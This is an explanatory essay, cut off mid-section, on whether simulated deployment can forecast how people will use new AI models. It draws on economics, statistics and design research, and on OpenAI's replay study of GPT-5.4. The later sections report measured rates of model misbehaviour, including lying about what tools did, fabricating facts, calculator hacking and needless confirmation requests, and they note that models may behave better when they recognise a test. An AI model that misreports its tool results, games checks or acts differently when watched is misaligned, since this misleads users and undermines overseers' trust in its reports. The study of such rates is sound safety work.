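# Can simulated deployment anticipate how people will use a new AI model?

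## Simulated deployment and the ways users change

Simulated deployment is any attempt to learn how a trained AI model will behave in use before its developer decides whether to deploy it, that is, to make it available to the public or the company's own staff. The developer imitates the users, their requests or the tools the model will work with. Some developers replay old conversations with the new model in place of the old one, and others write programs that play the users. Both methods rely largely on what people did with earlier systems, but people change what they do when a system gains abilities, and some find uses for it that no earlier record contains. Researchers and developers disagree about how much of this change a simulation can anticipate.

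Ability tests show what a model can do, but the decision to release it also depends on what it will do, and how often, when ordinary people bring it ordinary requests. OpenAI argues in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) that knowing this matters more as models grow more capable. Safety testers mostly write their prompts by hand or pick ones that caused trouble before. These prompts are good for finding rare, serious failures, but they reveal little about how often a failure will occur after release, because nobody knows how often real users send anything like them. Even a failure that occurs in only one of every 100,000 conversations will occur about 10,000 times in a billion conversations. A developer who learns the rate before release can retrain the model, add a safeguard or delay the release.

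The other way to learn is to release the model and watch. Under a policy of iterative deployment, a developer releases successive models and corrects each based on how people use it. According to OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company once expected artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the work people do, to arrive in one jump, but now expects a series of steadily more useful systems. If that is right, the current system is the best source of lessons about the next. By deploying it, the developer should learn which misuses and threats occur in practice, and everyone else gets time to adjust. OpenAI had already conceded in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) that it could not predict all the ways people would use or abuse its technology. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use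 of one model exposed failures that the pre-release tests had missed, and that the company paused access.

The drawback of iterative deployment is that people have already used the model by the time developers learn from it. Simulated deployment lets developers learn some of the same things earlier. Both methods assume that the next round of use will be similar enough to the last one to learn from.

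### Three kinds of simulation

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's procedure for replaying recorded conversations with a new model. The researchers randomly sample user messages from recent traffic to a model already in service. They keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message, delete the rest, and have the new model write the next reply. For example, if a tenant described a dispute with her landlord over several messages and then asked for a letter, the new model would receive her messages and the old model's earlier answers, then write its own letter. A language model checks each reply for a fixed list of misbehaviours, and the share of replies that fail is the forecast. After release, the researchers run the same checks on real traffic and compare the results with the forecast. Because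 the user messages are already recorded, the procedure cannot show how users would change their behaviour in response to the new model. The tenant wrote her request to the old model, and she cannot react to the new model's letter. The forecasts were still informative across several releases, though Williams and colleagues limit them to the kind of traffic they sampled.

A user simulator is a program, usually a language model instructed to play a person, that replies to the model under test, so the conversation can run for as many turns as the tester wants. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes two jobs for such programs, writing the user's turns and judging how the model did. Their main appeal is speed. At Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, a batch of 100 simulated runs of a customer-service agent takes under ten minutes, according to *Screen Before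 You Serve* (2026), and the bank uses them to weed out faulty versions before customers meet them. Meshi and Goldman (2026), in *ConvApparel*, a Google project on simulated shoppers, add a harder requirement. Because developers want to use simulators to test unfamiliar systems, a simulator must respond believably to systems unlike the one in its training data. It can fail to do this without anyone noticing. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) points out that a simulator can match how often real people object to one assistant and still not change that rate when the assistant changes. Its predictions about the new assistant would then be wrong.

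In a synthetic population, the simulated users also interact with one another. Park, Morris and colleagues (2022), in *Social Simulacra*, built an early synthetic population for people who design online communities, where many problems appear only once a community has grown. The designer supplies a goal, some rules and about ten sample members. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, expands these into a thousand members who post, reply and sometimes troll, and the designer can change a rule and run the community again. Later populations are far larger. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes AgentSociety, which has over 10,000 agents in a simulated city, and OASIS, which simulates social media with up to a million agents, among whom misinformation spreads and groups polarise. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), agents acting for customers and businesses find each other, talk and trade.

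*MatrAIx* (2026) offers about a million personas, but they try out products separately, so it is a very large bank of user simulators rather than a population in this sense. Interaction matters for new uses because many people pick up a use from somebody else, and only a simulation whose users can copy one another could show it spreading. It is unclear whether the simulated copying would resemble real copying. Park and colleagues say explicitly that they do not aim to predict what will happen, and *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) disputes that connecting convincing role-players in a network is enough to simulate a society.

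### What a new capability changes

A model's use distribution is the mix of requests and situations it handles, including each one's share of the traffic. A new capability can change this distribution in three ways.

The proportions of existing uses can change. If a model gets better at code, programmers may use it more often while the number of people asking for recipes stays the same. Proportions also shift for reasons largely unrelated to the model, such as the season or the news. In these cases, the record already contains every kind of conversation, but in outdated proportions.

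People can also pursue an old goal differently. A programmer who used to paste in a broken function and ask what was wrong with it may now give the model the whole codebase and ask it to find and fix the fault. The goal is still working code, but the model now reads files, runs commands and makes changes, perhaps unsupervised for an hour, and it can go wrong in ways it couldn't when it only wrote a two-paragraph answer. Counting requests by topic would miss this change, because both requests are about programming.

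People also find new uses, meaning kinds of use that were absent or negligible before the capability existed. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) gives an example from the first two years in which outside developers could build on GPT-3. People used the model to speed up existing tasks like copywriting and summarising, but also to synthesise large volumes of written feedback, which the company says was previously infeasible.

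There is no sharp line between a new use and an old use that has grown. The feedback work, for example, could be classed as summarising, which would make it growth in an old use. Whether a study reports that use changed therefore depends partly on how finely it divides the categories.

### Co-adaptation

While users adjust to a model, its developer adjusts the model to them. This loop is called co-adaptation, a term from research on office software. In her MIT doctoral thesis, *Users and Customizable Software*, Wendy Mackay (1990) defined co-adaptive phenomena as those in which the environment affects human behaviour while human behaviour also affects the environment. People adapt to a program, and they also adapt it to their own purposes. In a later essay, *From Gaia to HCI*, Mackay explains that she took the idea from co-evolution, in which living things alter the conditions they evolve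 under. She wanted a separate word because co-evolution involves changes in DNA and takes far longer.

Her evidence came from two field studies. In the first, she spent two years following people in a large company who used the Information Lens, a program that sorts e-mail by rules the user sets up. The users twice redefined the system completely, which led many more of their colleagues to adopt it. In the second, she studied how 51 staff members of Project Athena, MIT's campus computing project, customised their software. Most made fewer changes over time. When a new version arrived, those who had customised the old one tended to make the new one behave like it, or refused to use it. A small group of highly technical people, whom Mackay calls lead users, explored new software first, and others borrowed their settings, rarely checking whether they were any good. Co-adaptation can therefore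 happen even when most people change their habits little, since a few inventive users may be enough to change what a system is for if many others borrow from them.

Chatbots differ from her case in who changes the software. Her users did it themselves, through settings files, while a chatbot's developer does it and the users mostly change what they ask for.

Mackay also concluded that researchers cannot isolate phenomena of this kind as natural scientists isolate theirs, because the phenomena change as people use the technology. Conversation replay does isolate them, by keeping users' behavior fixed while changing the model. That seems reasonable if users' behavior changes slowly compared with the pace of model releases, but risky if it doesn't.

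### Three senses of "unanticipated"

Reports of surprising uses often fail to distinguish between claims of very different strength. The weakest claim is that the developer did not plan the use. Many unplanned uses surprise nobody, and some designers deliberately allow for them. A much stronger claim is that nobody foresaw the use. Supporting it requires searching what researchers, critics and hobbyists wrote beforehand, because the developer's own surprise doesn't show that everyone else was surprised. An intermediate claim is that people foresaw the use but not its scale.

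In its 2022 review, OpenAI said it had stopped hundreds of actors who were misusing GPT-3 in ways that it either "didn't anticipate" or had anticipated without expecting them "to be so prevalent". It gave spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies as examples, without saying which group each belonged to. The company had prepared mainly for political disinformation and malware. To guard against disinformation in the form of long misleading articles, it capped the length of the model's output. It then learned from a pilot study that the caps had little effect on violations, and came to suspect that short posts might be the greater risk.

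A simulation has to do something different for each kind of surprise. If only the scale of a use was a surprise, the developer could already have described the use and tested for it, and lacked only an estimate of how common it would be. If the developer missed a use that other people could see, a simulator with wider knowledge might suggest it. Something similar happened when 16 designers tried Park and colleagues' tool. Participants came across uses they had not considered, such as members of a Pittsburgh events group looking for company on a sightseeing trip. The language model could presumably produce that example because people online had been doing similar things for years. A use that nobody had foreseen is harder to find, and it is not obvious what evidence would show that a simulator can do so.

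### The rate of misbehaviour

A short formula shows where a change in use enters a forecast. Divide all of a model's conversations into situations. Let *w* be the share of conversations that fall into a given situation, and *m* the chance that the model misbehaves in it. The rate of misbehaviour in deployment is the sum, over all situations, of share times chance:

rate = Σ (*w* × *m*)

Replay gets *m* from the new model, because the new model writes the replies. It takes *w* from the old model's traffic:

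replay forecast = Σ (*w*_old × *m*_new)

real rate = Σ (*w*_new × *m*_new)

Williams and colleagues write the forecast as *r*(X → Y), where X is the model that replies and Y is the deployment that supplied the conversations, and therefore the mix of situations. The error that comes from changed use is Σ ((*w*_new − *w*_old) × *m*_new), where *w* is each situation's share of use and *m* is the model's rate of misbehaviour in it. If the model were equally likely to misbehave in every situation, this error would be zero however much the shares changed. It grows when use shifts towards situations in which the model behaves unusually badly or unusually well.

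In a hypothetical example, a new model misbehaves in 0.01% of ordinary conversations. After release, people discover a new use that makes up 2% of traffic, where the model misbehaves in 1% of conversations.

| Situation | Share of real traffic | Chance of misbehaviour | Cases per 100,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations | 98% | 0.01% | 9.8 |
| New use | 2% | 1% | 20 |
| All conversations | 100% | | 29.8 |

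Replay uses only ordinary conversations, so it forecasts 10 cases of misbehaviour per 100,000 conversations. The real rate is 29.8, almost three times as high, because the new use makes up one conversation in fifty but produces about two-thirds of the misbehaviour. Replaying more of the old traffic would make the forecast of 10 more precise but would not bring it closer to the real rate.

Suppose instead that the use had already existed, at 0.1% of the old traffic. Replay would then forecast about 11 cases per 100,000, still far too low. But the developer would have real examples, and could replay more of them to measure the 1% misbehaviour rate more precisely, guess that the use might grow to 2% of traffic, and recalculate. With a new use, the developer has no examples to reweight and has to invent the conversations as well as guess their share. Reweighting can also fail when users pursue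 an old goal in a new way. If "programming" counts as one situation, its share may hold steady while misbehaviour within it becomes more likely, and the forecast will miss the rise unless the developer separates pasted snippets from whole codebases.

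## The view that past behaviour cannot reveal new uses

When a use is new, the developer has no old conversations to reweight. On the most pessimistic view of simulated deployment, nothing else in the record can help, because what people did with a weaker model cannot reveal what they will do with a stronger one. Anyone arguing for this view has to combine work from economics, statistics, theoretical biology and design research, most of it older than chatbots. Some of that work consists of mathematical proofs, but they tend to be too narrow to establish the view.

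### People replan when conditions change

In the early 1970s, economists used large statistical models to advise governments. They fitted a model to past data, used it to simulate different policies, and compared the results. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that such simulations could give no useful information about the policies' actual effects. Economists call his argument the Lucas critique.

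The models he had in mind have this form:

next state of the economy = *F*(*y*, *x*, *θ*, *ε*)

Here *y* is the present state of the economy, *x* is the government's policy and *ε* is a random shock. The numbers in *θ* measure how people respond to their circumstances, such as how much of an extra dollar they spend. An economist estimates *θ* from past data, holds it fixed and varies *x*. Lucas objected that *θ* doesn't stay fixed, because it summarises choices people made under the old policy, given what they expected to happen next. When the policy changes, people's expectations change, so they choose differently and *θ* changes too.

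One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy new equipment. Two other economists, Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson, had estimated the effect of such credits by assuming that firms would expect them to be permanent. But governments often offer them briefly, to fight a slump, and a firm that expects a credit to end has a strong reason to buy now. Lucas calculated that switching on a credit that firms regard as frequent but always short-lived would raise the stock of equipment they want about seven times as much as switching on a permanent credit of the same size. When he assumed a more realistic pattern, with the same credit absent for five years on average and then lasting for one, the effect was still about 4.5 times as large.

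Lucas also showed how a model could fit its data very well and still mislead. In his example, sellers can see their own prices but not the general price level. When all prices rise, each seller partly mistakes the rise for extra demand for his own goods and produces more. As long as average inflation holds steady, an economist will find a reliable link between inflation and output. If the government then raises inflation permanently, sellers come to expect it and the extra output disappears, even if the model had fit the data well for years.

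Conversation replay depends on a similar assumption, that users will keep their habits when the model changes. The habits recorded in the log are responses to the old model. If that model lost track of long jobs, users learned to split them into short steps, which they wouldn't bother to do if the new model could manage the whole job. Accurate forecasts across several modest upgrades wouldn't show that replay can predict use after a large jump in ability.

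Lucas still praised short-term forecasters, who kept their models accurate by refitting them often and letting *θ* drift. He thought people usually adapt slowly, so recent behaviour is a fair guide to the next few months, except when people grasp a change at once. For example, if a government announces a temporary surcharge on income tax, people keep up their spending out of smaller incomes, so the share of income they spend rises immediately. How well past behaviour predicts the use of a new chatbot model therefore depends a lot on how quickly users notice what it can do.

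Lucas also proposed a remedy: estimating how *θ* varies with the policy. This requires a theory of what people want and expect, and he thought it workable where the government follows a stable rule that everyone understands. He thought an accurate assessment would be difficult or perhaps impossible where the policy was new, as the American investment credit was in 1962. A simulator built on users' goals would be a similar remedy with the same weakness. In the first weeks after a release, many users have only a vague idea of what the model can do, so the simulator would have to reproduce their mistaken beliefs as well as their goals. Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, reports that other economists thought Lucas's objection also applied to his remedy, and proposes modelling the policymaker's choices too. With chatbots, that would mean modelling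 the developer, who keeps retraining the model in response to what users do.

The critique applies most directly to existing kinds of behaviour. Lucas's consumers and firms change how much they consume and invest. To describe a new use, an economist would have to add a term to *F*.

### Situations with no old examples

Statisticians often correct for a changed mix by reweighting. If a situation made up 1% of the old traffic and will make up 3% of the new, each old example of it counts three times. In the notation of the rate formula, the weight is *w*_new / *w*_old. Reweighting works only if every situation that will occur in the new traffic also occurred in the old, which statisticians call the overlap condition:

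*w*_old > 0 wherever *w*_new > 0

Where *w*_old is zero, the weight would require dividing by zero, and there would be no old example to apply it to anyway.

Of the arguments for the pessimistic view, this one comes closest to a proof of impossibility. Suppose a new use will make up 2% of traffic, and two new models behave identically except that one never misbehaves in the new use and the other always does. Replaying old conversations gives the same forecast for both. Their real rates of misbehaviour differ by two percentage points, so the forecast must be wrong by at least one percentage point for one of them. No analysis of the same replies can reduce that minimum error.

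The proof assumes that the forecaster has only the old conversations, but a developer also has the new model. The developer can type any request into it and read the reply, and so can measure the chance of misbehaviour in any given situation. But somebody still has to think of the situation and estimate how common it will be. If a use is absent from the old conversations, they can't supply the idea or the estimate. A model of users' goals might, but only by adding assumptions that can't be checked against those conversations.

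A use that was very rare in old traffic is a lesser problem. If a use makes up 0.001% of old traffic, a random sample of 100,000 conversations will contain one example on average, and about 37% of samples will contain none. If the use then grows to 2% of traffic, each old example has to represent 2,000 new ones, and one conversation is too few to measure a misbehaviour rate of 1%. But a company with a billion conversations on file has about 10,000 examples of this use, which it can find by searching rather than sampling if it knows what to search for.

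### How much is still unseen

A developer might hope at least to measure how much of its traffic belongs to kinds it has never seen. Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good worked out a way to do this while breaking German codes in the Second World War. The Good-Turing estimate is

share still unseen ≈ *N*₁ / *N*

where *N* is the number of conversations in the sample and *N*₁ is the number of kinds that occur in it exactly once. To see why it works, take one conversation at random out of the sample and look for its kind among the rest. The kind will be missing exactly when it occurred only once, and the chance of that is *N*₁ / *N*. If the next conversation comes from the same mix as all the others, its chance of belonging to an unseen kind must be about the same.

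Suppose a developer sorts a million conversations into kinds and finds 200 kinds that occur once. The estimate is 200 / 1,000,000, or 0.02%, so about one new conversation in 5,000 will be of a kind the developer has never seen. If the model misbehaved in all of these, they would add about 20 cases per 100,000 conversations, and if it misbehaved in 1% of them, they would add 0.2. The developer can therefore put a rough ceiling on the harm from situations it knows nothing about, as long as conditions stay the same.

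A new capability breaks the assumption that the next conversation comes from the same mix as the old ones. If people invent a use that takes up 2% of traffic, the old log still gives an estimate of 0.02%, which is a hundred times too low. A larger log would not help, because the estimate depends only on old conversations and not on what the new model can do. It would be 0.02% whether the next model is slightly better at spelling or can run a computer unattended for a day.

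The estimate also depends on how finely the developer sorts uses into kinds. If every distinct letter is its own kind, almost every kind occurs only once and the estimated unseen share is near 100%, whereas a broad kind such as "help with a letter" almost never occurs only once. A developer that kept the kinds fixed could still repeat the calculation after each release. A jump in the number of kinds that occur once would suggest that users were trying new things, although by then they would already have the model.

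### Uses that nobody can list

Stuart Kauffman, an American theoretical biologist, has a broader argument that would apply to simulators and experts as well as to logs. To predict a planet's path, a physicist first decides which quantities matter, such as position and momentum. This fixes the set of all possible states, called the phase space, before any calculation begins. Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012), in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*, argue that biologists cannot do the same for evolution, because organisms keep acquiring new functions, and each adds a quantity that nobody could have written down earlier. They say that new surroundings "enable" new forms of life, making them possible without determining which will appear.

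Kauffman illustrates the central step in *Beyond Reductionism Twice* (2013) by asking for all the uses of a screwdriver. He argues that they have no definite number, especially once the screwdriver can be combined with other objects. Uses also lack the natural order that lets a person count through whole numbers. He concludes that no algorithm can list all the uses and that, in general, no algorithm can find a new one. He then extends the argument from living things to the economy. The argument seems to fit a language model even better than a screwdriver, since the model does something different with every text it receives.

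Kauffman's conclusion doesn't quite follow from his two premises. A computer can print every possible English sentence in order of length, with sentences of equal length in alphabetical order. It would eventually print "use it to open a tin of paint" and every other use that can be described in a sentence. The list would be useless, because nearly all of it would be nonsense and the computer would have no way to pick out the sentences that describe something worth doing. The difficulty is therefore in recognising a use, which people do all the time, and the premises do not show that a program could never learn to do it.

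A better defence of Kauffman is that some descriptions mean nothing until the world has changed. A reader in 1850 could not have understood "use it to replace a laptop battery". His argument is therefore strongest over long periods, in which people invent many other things. When a developer forecasts the next few months, most of the relevant objects already exist. The developer also needs to anticipate only the uses likely to make up a noticeable share of traffic or do serious harm.

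Longo and colleagues also point out that very little of what is possible ever happens. Even if every particle in the universe had been making proteins as fast as physics allows, trying every 200-amino-acid protein would take 10³⁹ times the universe's lifetime, so which ones exist depends on history. Similarly, which uses of a chatbot catch on may depend on who happened to try what first, and a simulator could get users' goals right and still fail to predict those uses. But Longo and colleagues also note that octopuses and vertebrates independently evolved remarkably similar eyes, and they grant that evolution is not simply random. If the need to see led to similar designs twice, someone who understands a need can sometimes guess what will meet it.

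### New uses that lead to others

Kauffman calls everything one step away from what exists now the adjacent possible. When somebody takes that step, new things come within reach, so the adjacent possible grows. In *The dynamics of correlated novelties* (2013), Tria, Loreto and colleagues turned this idea into a mathematical model they could compare with data.

They imagine an urn of coloured balls, where each colour stands for something a person might do. At every step someone draws a ball at random, notes the colour, and puts the ball back with *ρ* extra balls of the same colour, so that whatever people do often becomes more likely. If the colour has never come up before, the person also adds *ν* + 1 balls in completely new colours. These stand for the possibilities that the novelty has opened. After *N* draws, the number of different colours drawn, *D*, grows as follows:

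*D* ∝ *N*^(*ν*/*ρ*) if *ν* < *ρ*

*D* ∝ *N* if *ν* > *ρ*

With *ρ* = 8 and *ν* = 5, the exponent is 0.625, so ten times as many draws produce about 4.2 times as many colours. Novelties keep appearing but make up a shrinking share of the draws. If *ν* is larger than *ρ*, they appear at a constant rate. *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017) contrasts this with an older urn model by Fred Hoppe, in which one novelty does not lead to another. In Hoppe's model the number of colours grows only logarithmically, so going from one million draws to ten million adds only as many colours as going from 100,000 to one million.

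Tria and colleagues found the first pattern, slowing growth with an exponent below one, in the words in books, the music people played on the website Last.fm, edits to Wikipedia and the tags people attached to web bookmarks. The exponent was 0.45 for the books and 0.77 for Wikipedia. At 0.77, new items still turn up at about 59% of their earlier rate once the record is ten times as long. Related events, such as plays of several songs by one artist, also came closer together than in randomly shuffled versions of the same data, both for individual users and for the whole crowd. The comparison rules out chance, but it doesn't show that one novelty caused the next, because a new album or a news story could send people to several related items at once.

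Most of the events counted as novelties were also new only to the person involved, such as a listener's first encounter with a famous song or a contributor's first edit of a page that others had edited for years. A new use of a chatbot, by contrast, is new or nearly new to everyone.

The results are partly encouraging for a forecaster, because if novelties arrive at a regular pace, the developer can predict roughly how many to expect. But the pace depends on *ν* and *ρ*, and a new capability would presumably raise *ν* by opening more possibilities at each step. The values fitted to the old data would then no longer apply, which is Lucas's problem again. The urn model also doesn't predict what the novelties will be, since its new balls come in arbitrary new colours. Tria and colleagues say that they leave the creative process itself in a black box. They could observe what people did but not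 the possibilities each novelty had opened.

The model gives a reason to look for new uses close to whatever is already new. Tria and colleagues point out that an innovation too far ahead of its time cannot take hold. For example, nobody could share videos over the slow modems of the early internet. But a use that depends on another new use becomes possible only after somebody has discovered the first one. A simulation in which users never build on one another's discoveries will miss such a use, even if it correctly predicts every discovery that comes first.

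### Tools that change the job

Designers of computer systems met a version of this problem long before chatbots. One of their standard methods is task analysis, a close study of how people do a job, which is covered in Carroll's (1997) review of the field, *Human-Computer Interaction*. In 1991, John Carroll, Wendy Kellogg and Mary Beth Rosson described a pattern they called the task-artifact cycle. Designers build a tool to suit the job they studied, but the tool makes some ways of working possible and rules out others, so people tend to end up doing a different job, which the designers then need to study. For example, a designer who watched programmers paste broken functions into a chatbot might conclude that they needed a bigger text box, but programmers have no reason to paste anything once the model can open the files itself.

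David Woods and Sidney Dekker, who study safety in fields such as aviation, call a related difficulty the envisioned world problem. They ask how studies of present work can guide the design of a system that will change that work, including what counts as expertise and how things go wrong. People tend to imagine several incompatible versions of the future, and their ideas easily lose touch with evidence. The same can happen when a language model is asked to invent future uses, because it can write a convincing scenario about almost anything.

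Neither idea proves that prediction must fail, and Woods and Dekker did not treat theirs as proof. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, they studied a proposed air traffic system in which aircraft would choose more of their own routes and controllers would step in only for exceptions. The system did not exist, so there were no records of people using it. The researchers instead taught its rules to working controllers, pilots and dispatchers and had them work through situations in it. A controller in such a system who steps in early may override pilots who had the situation under control, but waiting leaves less time to act.

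The participants knew the job and its goals, and they could apply that knowledge to unfamiliar rules. A simulated user would need something similar. But air traffic is a favourable case, because the planners had already written the rules and everyone agreed that the purpose was still to get aircraft safely to their destinations. A new chatbot comes with no such rules, and its users may not know what they want from it until they have tried it. It also matters that Dekker and Woods used real practitioners, who could notice problems that nobody had programmed them to notice.

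### GPT-3's first two years

OpenAI's 2022 review of two years of outside access to GPT-3 contains evidence that developers do misjudge how people will use a new model. The company had studied misuse beforehand, publishing research on malicious uses of AI in 2018 and on GPT-2, the previous model, in 2019. It had also worked with outside experts on influence operations, which are organised attempts to manipulate public opinion. But it had built its detection systems mainly to catch political disinformation and malware, and then also encountered drug spam and racist role-play.

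A detection system designed to find political content should find it more easily than anything else, so the amount of other misuse OpenAI noticed suggests that there was plenty of it. How much of each kind there was is hard to judge, because OpenAI says only that it stopped hundreds of actors, not how many of them were sending spam or role-playing. OpenAI also says that spam and role-play had not featured *as prominently* as influence operations in its early risk assessments, so someone may have listed them but given them little weight.

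The episode is weaker evidence that logs cannot reveal new uses than it seems, because OpenAI had no comparable record of public use to replay when it first gave outsiders access. Its expectations came from research and expert advice, and OpenAI learned from real traffic where they fell short. It also found that existing academic tests often failed to reflect the misuse it saw, partly because their prompts were unlike real ones. By 2022 its logs contained the spam and the role-play, so replaying those logs could have shown how a later model would respond to both.

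Selling dubious medicine was also an old goal. Spammers had been doing it by e-mail for years, and a tool that wrote advertisements cheaply was bound to interest them. Someone who considered spammers' existing goals could have predicted this use without reading any GPT-3 conversations, although its scale would have been harder to predict.

### The telephone companies and idle chatter

The telephone is a standard example of users deciding what a technology is for. The sociologist Claude Fischer (1990) argues in *Gardez le contact! L'industrie du téléphone découvre la sociabilité* that its promoters saw it as the telegraph's descendant and assumed people would use it the same way, for short practical messages. Customers used it to chat, and kept doing so despite the industry's resistance. In an interview with WNYC Studios, Fischer said that for about half a century the companies printed notices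 in their directories telling customers to be quick and get off the line. The policy began to change in the 1920s, when the companies saw Americans taking up the car, then used largely for leisure, much faster than the telephone. New managers from marketing and journalism were also replacing the old telegraph men. One of them compared the earlier policy to a car industry telling its customers not to drive on Sundays.

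Fischer's wider conclusion, that consumers ultimately decide which uses prevail, has a good deal of support. According to Reed (2000), in *Book Review*, his later book *America Calling* draws on company documents, advertisements, voter and census records, and a study of three towns in northern California. Reed questions the selection of some documents but accepts the overall argument.

The telephone, however, is a poor example of an unforeseeable use. Fischer told WNYC Studios that the companies always knew their customers chatted. Smithsonian magazine's *Texting Isn’t the First New Technology Thought to Impair Social Skills* describes a 1909 survey in which one telephone manager found that 30% of calls were "idle gossip", lasting seven and a half minutes on average. In 1880, four years after Alexander Graham Bell introduced the telephone, Mark Twain wrote a comic sketch about overhearing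 his wife on it. By 1911, a Californian company was advertising the telephone as a cure for farm wives' loneliness. Managers could see this use in their records, but many disapproved of it. They may also have had a financial reason, since long chats earned nothing extra where customers paid a flat rate for local calls.

The pessimistic view has more support if the forecast is made earlier, in 1876, when the only records available were the telegraph's. A developer replaying an old model's conversations before a much more capable one appears is in roughly the same position. Telegraph companies charged by the word, so few people paid to gossip, and nothing in the records pointed to a figure like 30%. A forecaster who looked at what friends and neighbours did in person would have had a better chance of expecting the chatter, but would still have had to guess the amount.

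## The view that recent conversations are a good enough guide

Chatbot developers mostly replace one model with a slightly better one. OpenAI released GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 within about seven months, and someone who used one of them to draft letters or check homework probably wanted much the same from the next. The most optimistic view of conversation replay relies on this continuity. People who hold it can accept Lucas's critique and still point out that he praised forecasters who refitted their models often. A developer that replays last month's traffic before each release is doing something similar, and uses that first appear after one release will be in the traffic it replays before the next.

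On this view, a new release changes *m* in the rate formula, the model's chance of misbehaving in a situation, much more than it changes *w*, the situation's share of use. Retraining might make a model three times as likely to invent a search result while the share of people asking it to search hardly changes. Replay would then measure the new *m* directly and rely on recent conversations only for *w*. The remaining forecast errors would come mostly from differences between the test setup and the real product, which engineers can fix.

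Replayed conversations also look real to the model, which matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a customer. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to distinguish tests from real use. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the items in every group of conventional tests.

### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

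The main evidence for this view is OpenAI's replay study of June 2026. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of three earlier models. All four were "Thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers used a GPT-5 model to grade for 20 misbehaviours. Eleven were kinds of forbidden content, such as hate speech or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's output.

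For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the team worked out afterwards what replay would have forecast. The test on GPT-5.4 was stricter because the researchers registered their forecasts and scoring rules in a public archive on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day, so they made the April forecasts without knowing the outcome, but OpenAI could not have used those forecasts to decide whether to release GPT-5.4.

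Replay was good at predicting the direction of large changes. The researchers compared it with OpenAI's usual test, which covers nine kinds of forbidden content and uses prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Over three releases, the real rate of one of these kinds of content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay got the direction right in 12 of them (92%) and the usual test in 7 (54%). Replay's accuracy was 84% when the researchers included the other misbehaviours they tracked.

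Three of the usual test's six misses concerned extremist content. Neither the old model nor the new one failed on any of the test's prompts in that area, so it predicted no change. Without those three cases, replay was right in 9 of 10 and the usual test in 7. When the real change was smaller than a factor of 1.5, neither method was much better than chance. Replay was right in 8 of 14 such cases and the usual test in 9.

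Replay also estimates a rate, which the usual test does not do directly. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the real rate is 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast might be 15 or 6.7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger. The table shows some results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies. The last two columns give the factor by which the replay forecast missed the real rate, and the same factor for a forecast that assumes GPT-5.4 would behave exactly like GPT-5.2.

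| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real | Error of replay | Error of assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
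| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

The first row is the best evidence for the optimistic view. GPT-5.4 misreported what its tools had done about three times as often as GPT-5.2, and replaying people's conversations with GPT-5.2 predicted this increase almost exactly.

### Compared with assuming no change

Replay did not beat the assumption of no change overall. It came closer for 11 of the 20 misbehaviours, but its average score was slightly worse, and the registered test showed no sign of an advantage (*p* = 0.66). Based on the published rates, the no-change assumption had a median error of a factor of about 1.5, the same as replay. Williams and colleagues point out that forecasts and real rates were strongly correlated over three releases (*r* = 0.91 on a logarithmic scale), but any method that can tell a rare misbehaviour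 from a common one will produce a high correlation, because the rates range from about one to several hundred per 100,000.

The registered score measures how probable each forecast made the observed number of cases, and a few common misbehaviours largely determine it. Replay gained almost as much from its success on lying about tools as it lost from its failure on fabricated facts. The team had first entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Correcting that error turned replay's lead in average score, which was not convincing, into a deficit.

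Replay's advantage over the usual test is also less certain than it looks from the percentages. The April forecasts at first clearly beat that test's estimates (*p* = 0.006), but the researchers then found a mistake that had made the usual test look worse than it was. Correcting it made the result borderline (*p* = 0.047), and they caution against treating it as confirmation because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes. The March forecasts, the only ones made before release, did not clearly beat either alternative.

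For 8 of the 11 misbehaviours whose rates changed by at least 1.5 times, replay came closer than the no-change assumption. This comparison favours replay, because selecting only rates that changed guarantees that the no-change assumption was wrong about all of them, and a developer cannot make that selection in advance. But the no-change assumption can never predict a large increase, and developers most need warning of large increases before a release. The results suggest using replay to warn of large changes and trusting it less to measure rates that stay about the same.

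### Changed conversations or a faulty simulation

A forecast can be wrong because people bring different conversations to the new model, or because the simulation fails to reproduce the product, for example by using a search tool that works differently. Williams and colleagues separated these two causes after people had started using GPT-5.4 and its conversations were available to them.

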